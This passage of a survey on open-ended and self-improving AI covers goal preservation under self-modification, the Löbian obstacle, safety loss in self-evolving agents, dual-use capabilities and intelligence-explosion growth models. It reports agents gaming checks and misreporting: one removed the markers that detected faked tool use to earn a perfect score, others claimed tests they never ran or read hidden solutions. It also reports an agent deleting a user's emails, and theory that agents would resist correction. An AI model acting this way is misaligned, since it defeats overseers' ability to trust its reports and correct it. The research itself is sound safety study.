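An open-ended system could be dangerous even if it never sought power, because nobody can know in advance what it will produce. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, attribute this unpredictability to designers having only indirect control. In ordinary machine learning, designers who want an accurate classifier reward accuracy, but in open-ended search they set up conditions that they hope will lead to something valuable, much as a government regulates an economy without choosing its products.

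Biological evolution shows how far results can stray from what a process selects for. Evolution favours survival and reproduction and doesn't specify intelligence, yet it produced human beings. People then developed desires of their own, and some use birth control, which defeats the evolutionary purpose of sexual desire. Ecoffet and colleagues add that this departure was often good, since art, justice and much else that people value would be inefficient if reproduction were the only aim.

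The evidence on steering such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads didn't solve it and devastated wildlife.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025) that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. Under the definition's novelty condition, an observer who stops learning today will always face later products that are harder to predict than earlier ones. A safety check done today may therefore be a poor guide to later products. A system that designs molecules might produce a hundred harmless ones that pass inspection, and then a poison of a kind the inspectors had never considered.

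The definition alone does not show that later products will be more harmful, since a surprising theorem can be safe. The learnability condition also helps somewhat, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting later products. This is a reason to monitor the system continuously rather than inspect it once. But the condition does not guarantee that the predictions will ever be good enough, or will improve quickly enough. Hughes and colleagues add that an AI with a better memory than ours might go on learning from its own products after people had stopped understanding them. For human observers, the system would then no longer be open-ended, and they could no longer supervise it properly.

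Sheth and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely. The case is weak evidence for the formal argument, because the cause was a memory fault that had little to do with open-ended discovery. But it shows that an agent can cause harm and be hard to stop without seeking power.

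One remedy is to guide the search. *OMNI* (2023) uses a model of what people find interesting to choose an agent's next tasks, and it suggests updating that model with feedback from people or other AI systems to make dangerous tasks less likely. Hughes and colleagues consider it an open problem how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small test of whether guidance can work. A robot must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally identifies bad options by trying them. A simulated crash does no damage and teaches the system something, but in a laboratory that makes real viruses, the first bad result might be the accident that the guidance was meant to prevent.

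## Whether goals and safety limits survive self-modification

A safety test examines a system as it is when tested, but a system that rewrites itself may have a different prompt, tools or weights a week later. Expectations about what will then happen to its goals and limits differ. Decision theory suggests that a rational agent will protect its goals, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Omohundro's list includes this drive to keep goals unchanged. Experience with machine learning, however, suggests that limits can disappear by accident, because a learner keeps whatever raises its score, and keeping a limit may not raise it.

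If self-modifying systems tend to preserve their goals, the designers' main task is to get those goals right at the start. But a system that starts out safe may not stay safe if self-modification tends to erase goals by accident.

### An agent that judges the future by its present goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when a rational agent would keep its goal unchanged in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent can alter its own behaviour or utility function at any step. One example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers want it to win games, but a bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score.

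Whether the program sends the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose it has ten games left and would win six of them without the change. After the change, it would win only one, because it would have no reason to look for good moves.

| How the agent values the future | Value without the change | Value with the change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedonistic": by whatever utility function it will have by then | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
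| "Ignorant": by its present utility function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| "Realistic": by its present utility function, predicting how the changed agent will play | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, can have the hedonistic agent's incentive to modify itself. Afterwards, it might care only about staying in operation to keep collecting maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shut it down. The ignorant agent has no reason to make this modification or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident.

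Only the realistic agent is safe from harmful changes of this kind. If its first policy is optimal, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as one that speeds up its calculations. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which would restrain even an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues proved their result without it.

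The theorem shows that the agent will keep its utility function, but not that it will keep the information fed into that function accurate. A realistic chess program might therefore tamper with the board software to make it report wins. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and it applies to bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers try to correct a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist for the same reason it refuses the chess command.

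Goal preservation can work against learning. Some designs let an agent's utility function change as it finds out what people value. A realistic agent would judge future changes by its current function, so it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring. Trying actions that look inferior helps an agent discover its mistakes about the world but lowers the reward it currently expects, so it has a reason to remove the habit.

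### Why an agent cannot easily trust its own copy

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, which is difficult if the successor is more intelligent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can still expect the champion to win. Similarly, an agent needs to establish general facts about its successor without working out everything the successor will do.

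The Gödel machine relies on proof, which looks like the natural way to ensure that goals and safety limits survive self-modification. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this approach that they called the Löbian obstacle. James Payor gives a simple version of it in *Working through a small tiling result*. A program has to say whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Taking the chocolate stands for behaving safely, and every program in the chain of successors should take it.

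A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The parent program takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove is good in a proof system T. Suppose someone offers the parent an exact copy of itself.

1. The parent must prove in T that the copy is good. The copy clearly takes the chocolate, so the parent still has to prove that it accepts only good successors.
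2. The copy accepts any program that T proves to be good. The parent must therefore prove in T that whatever T proves to be good really is good.
3. This has to hold for every program, including one that refuses the chocolate and so is not good. The parent must therefore prove in T that T never proves that program to be good.
4. An inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false. Proving that T never proves a particular falsehood therefore means proving in T that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can do that for itself.

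The parent program has to reject an exact copy of itself, even though the copy is good as long as everything the proof system T proves is true. This obstacle is named after Löb's theorem, a more general result about what a proof system can establish about its own proofs.

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system, which the parent's stronger system can prove reliable. But each generation can then prove less than the last, which is the opposite of self-improvement, and an agent that starts with ten such levels runs out after ten generations.

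Payor instead redefines a "good" program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. The copy never accepts a successor without such a proof, so the parent can approve it immediately. Payor calls this remedy brittle. The parent still rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although that program ought to be acceptable. Anyone who wants to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate still has to trust the proof system.

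An agent can also settle for less than certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that some of these agents, which use updateless decision theory, would have no reason to modify themselves. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

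In the simplest version, the agent chooses all its future behaviour at once. If its results depend only on how it behaves, modifying itself cannot be better than behaving from the start as its modified self would. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot foresee.

They also consider an agent that decides about one situation at a time and whose separate decisions can work against each other. Suppose the agent presses a button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red has the higher expected payoff. It would do better to rewrite itself to always press green. The proof for this kind of agent has to assume that such cases do not arise,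 an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

The Löbian obstacle has not delayed the self-modifying systems that researchers have built, because these systems do not require proofs before making changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents judge new agents by their test scores. The theorem about realistic agents also offers them little protection, since they do not choose changes by predicting the consequences for a fixed utility function. A system could also lose a limit by accident and later become an agent that protects its goals, in which case it would protect the altered ones.

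### What a score leaves unprotected

A safety limit can disappear even if it has no effect on the system's score. Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of deleting the limit by accident, and nothing restores it. The chance that it survives 50 edits is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A limit that lowers the score is likely to disappear sooner, because the system will favour versions without it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests that they had not run. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these false claims, and used markers in the agents' records to distinguish real tool use from invented use. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, a safeguard it had been instructed not to remove. A heuristic in EURISKO had exploited its evaluator in a similar way, by getting credit for other rules' discoveries.

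Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found another case while testing Hyperagents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The software left the hidden tests and reference solutions in the version history of the coding exercises, and the model sometimes looked them up. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same flaw. The older models in the original coding experiments may not have exploited it, so a faulty evaluator can seem sound until a more capable model exploits its flaw. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

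### Safety losses when the improver stays fixed

Much of the evidence that models lose their safety limits comes from systems that do not recursively improve themselves. Some comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which people choose data and train an existing model on it. Pu and colleagues cite work showing that this can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. The same might happen to a model that trains on its own material, but that is an inference until somebody tests it.

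In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call such changes "misevolution" when the results are unintended and harmful. The procedure that made the changes stayed the same, so these experiments concern self-improvement without recursion.

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself Python problems. All the models became less safe, although the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Some of the models were "base" models, which usually haven't had most of a developer's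 safety training, so they had fewer limits to lose than a finished product. But an agent trained to operate a computer also lost limits it clearly had. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it followed such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. In a memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent saved notes on the lessons it drew from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In their workflow experiment, a program ran 20 rounds of search for the arrangement of steps that did best on coding tasks. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful code.

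| System | Result | Before | After | After, with a corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Improved workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Improved workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The corrective instruction was for the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and for the second system to consider safety when it combined answers. The improved workflow looked harmless: it made three separate attempts at a task and then chose among them, tending to favour the most detailed. That helps with ordinary programming, but when the request is harmful, the most detailed answer can also be the most dangerous.

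An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent's behaviour every ten. It stayed safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. In other tests, the researchers gave models a set of past experiences and a new request. Several leading models repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these tests. But the researchers had written the memories themselves, so the tests do not show how often an agent would learn such misleading lessons on its own.

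The failures involving tools are serious, but they are weaker evidence that agents lost safety limits, because the tests don't show that the agents were more careful before they began to collect tools. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a riskier one. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the riskier tasks. Even the best model rejected only about 7% of outside software that contained hidden malicious code. An instruction to assess the software's safety raised that figure to 69%.

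### Faults that later versions inherit

Roesner and Kohno tested three systems in which an agent can change the agent that makes later changes: the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Their findings are therefore directly relevant to recursive self-improvement. The underlying language model stayed the same in all three systems.

Researchers gave each system a poisoned benchmark, which an agent could pass only by writing code that skipped a routine security check of a website's identity. They then gave the resulting agents ten ordinary programming tasks, three times each, where skipping the check was unnecessary and unsafe. In both runs of Hyperagents and all three runs of SICA, the agents skipped it in all 30 solutions. Agents that had evolved on a clean version never skipped it.

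The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate. Its standard prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and it produced no insecure tools until Roesner and Kohno rewrote that prompt. Even then, the result depended on the language model. All 30 solutions were insecure with one model and none were with two others, though one of those two had written insecure code in both of the other systems. A model's usual behavior is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave inside a self-modifying system.

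Roesner and Kohno next took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark, plus a task on this fault | 27 | 30 | 30 |
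| One that penalised this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Insecure code could also pass the clean benchmark, so that benchmark did not remove the fault. The security benchmark included a task on this fault, but its wording did not mention a secure web address, the cue for the bad habit. Agents therefore passed the task about half the time without losing the habit and went on writing insecure code elsewhere.

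Only the benchmark that penalised the fault made a large difference. Only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. SICA replaced it with a conditional one and then wrote safe code on all the test tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one, which it still sometimes used.

SICA has a committee of three model reviewers that considers every proposed change, but it let the insecure instructions through. In one run, the part of the system that proposes changes described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction survived because it helped the agent pass the benchmark.

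Roesner and Kohno ran each condition only once or twice, using a benchmark designed to mislead. Their results are strong evidence that later versions can inherit a fault, but weaker evidence that recursion makes this worse. The fault was in the coding instructions or tools, not in the improvement procedure, so a system with a fixed improvement procedure would probably have passed it on too. As Pu and colleagues point out, studies of revised improvement procedures have focused more on gains in ability than on whether limits held and people could still intervene.

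### Rewarding safety directly

If safety limits disappear because nothing rewards agents for keeping them, designers can try adding a reward. When the benchmark penalised the security fault, SICA and Hyperagents wrote safe code again. AI agents might look for such remedies themselves, since a search that can raise a coding score might also raise a safety score. If that worked, developers could run a search after each self-modification to repair any damage, and automated improvement would not have to make systems less safe.

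This is good evidence against the view that automated improvement must make systems less safe. Automated search can raise safety scores as well as coding scores, and developers could run it after each self-modification to repair any damage. But the agents were improving other, smaller models, so the study does not show that a self-modifying system can preserve its own limits.

An automated search for remedies would also be limited to failures that somebody has noticed, defined and devised a test for. It would try many remedies and keep the ones that score best, so a remedy that worsens an untested failure would score the same as one that doesn't affect it. Suppose researchers train a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes, and the training also makes it less willing to admit doubt. If they test only whether it still agrees with mistakes, they will count the training as a success.

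Even a test for the right failure may miss it. The security benchmark included a task about the same fault the contaminated agents carried, but the fault persisted. The benchmark that worked came from people who already knew what the fault was and which words triggered it.

A system may also learn to defeat the test. One failure measured in the Darwin Gödel Machine was agents falsely claiming to have run software, and the agent with the perfect score had only removed the means of detecting those claims. An outside evaluator therefore needs to check a falling failure rate, just as one needs to check a claim of recursive self-improvement.

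Rare failures are hard to measure. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Over a million tasks, the same agent would fail about 100 times. Self-modification makes rare failures even harder to measure, because a long record of safe behaviour by one version may not apply to the next.

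## Why breadth makes dangerous abilities harder to rule out

A system can become more dangerous by learning something new, even if its goals and limits stay the same. An assistant that can learn any field can learn the harmful ones too. If it always does what its user asks, then even if it never seeks power, whether it causes harm depends on who is using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that human misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended".

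### One skill, two uses

Developers cannot rule out dangerous abilities just by leaving harmful fields out of training, because those fields share skills with useful ones. A programmer repairing a faulty login page first looks for an input that gets past the password check, and can then use it either to write a patch or to break in. A machine that has practised only repairs has therefore learned much of what an attack requires.

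In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an early demonstration from drug discovery. Their software proposed new molecules for medicines and normally marked down those likely to be toxic. When the researchers made it favour toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. It could do this because it had already learned to identify likely poisons in order to avoid them. Nobody made or tested the molecules, and making one would have been a separate and difficult job.

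A broad training programme can have a similar effect without anyone reversing a preference. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is its earlier model K3 with much more training across hundreds of domains. The launch announcement reports gains in every domain. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the launch, reports that the model also got steadily better at finding and exploiting software faults as training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems.

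The overlap also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that a freely available model lets people check old code that rarely gets a security review. But defenders have to find and repair every fault, since a single unrepaired one is enough for an attacker.

### How long a test result lasts

Testers look for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks from a list, such as exploiting a known software fault. The list grows faster than the number of fields the model covers, because a harmful project may need several abilities at once. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers cannot try every combination in depth, so they have to guess which ones matter most.

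A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. A better harness alone can greatly raise a model's score, as it did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Government testers try to allow for this. When British and American agencies examined Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, they compared it with American models whose safeguards they had switched off to measure the most those models could do. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

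More testing gradually reduces these uncertainties for a fixed model, but a system that keeps learning may have changed since it was tested. The following invented timeline involves an agent that stores what it learns as text, and a test of 100 tasks that involve sabotaging industrial equipment.

| Date | What happens | Sabotage tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Testers examine the agent, and its developer approves it | 2 |
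| 10 March | A water company gives it 9,000 manuals and fault reports, which it summarises | Not tested |
| 11–31 March | It practises diagnosing faults and keeps notes on its mistakes | Not tested |
| 1 April | Testers repeat the original test | 30 |

The agent's weights are the same on both test dates, and the first test was accurate. The agent learned which settings make pumps fail, because engineers need to know this to keep the pumps running.

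Recursa, the system that learned a law firm's files, shows that a change of this size is possible, at least in harmless work. Its model's weights also stayed fixed, and most of its gains came from practice rather than studying the files. If our imaginary agent learned the same way, testers who examined it on 11 March, just after it had read the manuals, would have found little sign of dangerous ability.

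Recursa's notes on its source material link back to the original documents, so an operator who found a dangerous ability could trace it and delete the relevant text. That may not remain possible, because Zhu and colleagues intend such notes to become training data for the model itself, and knowledge in the weights is much harder to remove.

A safety result therefore needs an expiry date or a rule for retesting. A developer can set the date by dividing the remaining margin by the fastest plausible rate of improvement. If the developer wants to act before a system reaches 50% on a test of a dangerous ability, and the system now scores 20%, the margin is 30 points. If scores rise by at most 5 points a month, the result stays valid for six months. But on Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 scored 33.3% and K3.1 Pro, about three months later, scored 81%. That is roughly 16 points a month, and at that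 rate a 30-point margin would last less than two months.

Even a score of zero can go out of date within months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks. Within a few months, leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, began solving some of the tasks, and Kimi K3 later did too. These were new models rather than one model that kept learning.

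Abilities can also jump after a single training run or a new set of documents, so an expiry date is not enough by itself. A rule could require a new test after each such event. A system that learns every day would then need constant testing, which is feasible only if the tests are quick and automatic. Developers could run those tests continuously and save slower ones, such as laboratory trials, for large changes, but they would have to accept that the quick tests might miss something.

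### Taking the knowledge out

If testing cannot keep up, developers might try to stop a model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biology that could be misused.

The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, more than 8% of the collection. A gentler version had a second program review the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and it cleared almost half of them. The simple filter therefore probably discarded a lot of harmless text about biology.

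The researchers tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but close to knowledge useful for weapons. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. One such safeguard, "circuit breaking", scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it but did not affect the filtered models.

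That is good evidence that filtering does more than hide knowledge. Still, 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the text the models had learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could go further. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

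The filter failed when the missing facts were supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both extra training and the summaries.

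This weakness matters more for a general learner than for an ordinary chatbot, because filtering determines only what a model knows at the start, and a general learner goes on to learn what it lacks. An agent that has a search engine, or has just received a company's archive, is in much the same position as the models given the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the material could also read it without the model's help. That is reassuring if the answer is in one paper, but less so if piecing it together from hundreds takes weeks of work.

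The same property can be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers. The company could offer a filtered model to everyone and supply the sensitive documents only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. It would have to control what the system reads, which would make an open-ended learner less useful.

The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so its results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of tests. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text without toxic material were not consistently harder to make toxic.

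Hacking may be harder to filter out of training than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's later training but kept general coding tasks. It measured the effect with a test that requires working attacks on real, recently disclosed software faults. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

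| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training would have added about 57 points to K3's score without the removal and added about 48 with it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. General coding practice may have taught the model most of what it needed. Moonshot also started from K3, which had already learned from its own training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data from the beginning. We cannot tell from this comparison which explanation matters more.

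Moonshot said it aimed to keep K3.1 Pro from extending what freely available models can do, which is a more modest goal than making it harmless. It also said the model remained behind the best closed ones. By Moonshot's own figures, people could already get slightly more help with hacking from DeepSeek.

Outside tests also suggest that a lot of ability remains. In the agencies' summer test, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. No open model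 had reached this level before. Retesting K3.1 Pro can warn defenders, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

A model that answers hard questions about biology may still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

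Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is evidence against assuming that high scores on biology questions translate into practical danger. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task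 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But it may have made the work easier than it would really be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks.

The trial's result also cannot be carried over to the models of late 2026. Two of the companies released new models while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case and call for continuous testing with real people. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held the novices back, but measuring how much that helps would require another trial.

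Developers have had to make decisions without such evidence. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

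## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

The faster AI systems improve, the sooner a safety test goes out of date. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the pace might keep rising until years of progress fit into months. I. J. Good predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and that prospect is still one of the main reasons people fear recursive self-improvement.

### The premise that Good left out

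Good's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could build a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow.

The last step needs another premise. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better, but each design takes twice as long as the one before because the easy improvements have already been made. If the first design takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. In this example, the first three statements are true and the machines never stop improving, but their progress slows down, so there is no explosion.

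An intelligence explosion requires each gain to make the next gain of the same size come sooner. Better machines do research faster, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Progress in AI would accelerate only if the machines' research speed rose faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

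### A model of the feedback loop

A simple growth model makes this comparison exact. Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software quality measures how much useful work those computers can do, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. The model has two rules:

software quality ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

research speed ∝ software quality

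The number r is called the returns to research effort. To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the research now runs twice as fast. Compared with the last doubling, it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

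| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 174 months |

The bottom row still describes recursive self-improvement, because each improvement speeds up the research that leads to the next one. The speedup is just too small to make up for the extra difficulty.

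In the top row, where r is 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than about 110 months however many doublings there are, so the model predicts infinitely good software in just over nine years. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, so an r above 1 today would mean a period of acceleration. The model does not predict how long that period would last.

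### Estimates of r

The main published estimates come from a 2025 essay by Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and Whitfill. They used historical data on three subfields of AI and measured research labour by counting the people who published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals were much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

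Other sources broadly agree. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25, taken from earlier work on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Chan and colleagues estimated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They wrote r as λ/β, where λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The simpler model above is the case where λ is 1.

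Averaging the estimates for the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

This result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, which is surprising if they sometimes duplicate each other's work. *GATE* starts from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. With these values, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last, so a tenfold acceleration would require about 42 doublings, which would make the software trillions of times better. With Chan and colleagues' values, it would require about 8.5 doublings, which would make the software a few hundred times better. Two estimates that both put r above 1 can therefore imply very different futures,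 though this comparison is rough because *GATE* measures research by spending rather than labour.

The estimates of r may also be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for example, improves greatly on older designs when there is a lot of computing power for training, but only modestly when there is little. With a fixed stock of computers, r could be lower. It could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could. The best guess is that r is somewhat above 1, but existing data cannot rule out a value below 1.

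### Work that stays slow

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, their part limits the whole, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster and the other 10% stays the same. The total time falls to

0.10 + 0.90/100 = 0.109

of what it was, so the whole becomes about 9 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time at all, the whole would be only 10 times faster. But if 99% of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole becomes 50 times faster, so automating the last few tasks can matter more than speeding up the rest.

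At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. The company has since added an automated reviewer, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Bottlenecks can therefore be automated too. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study from July 2026 in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

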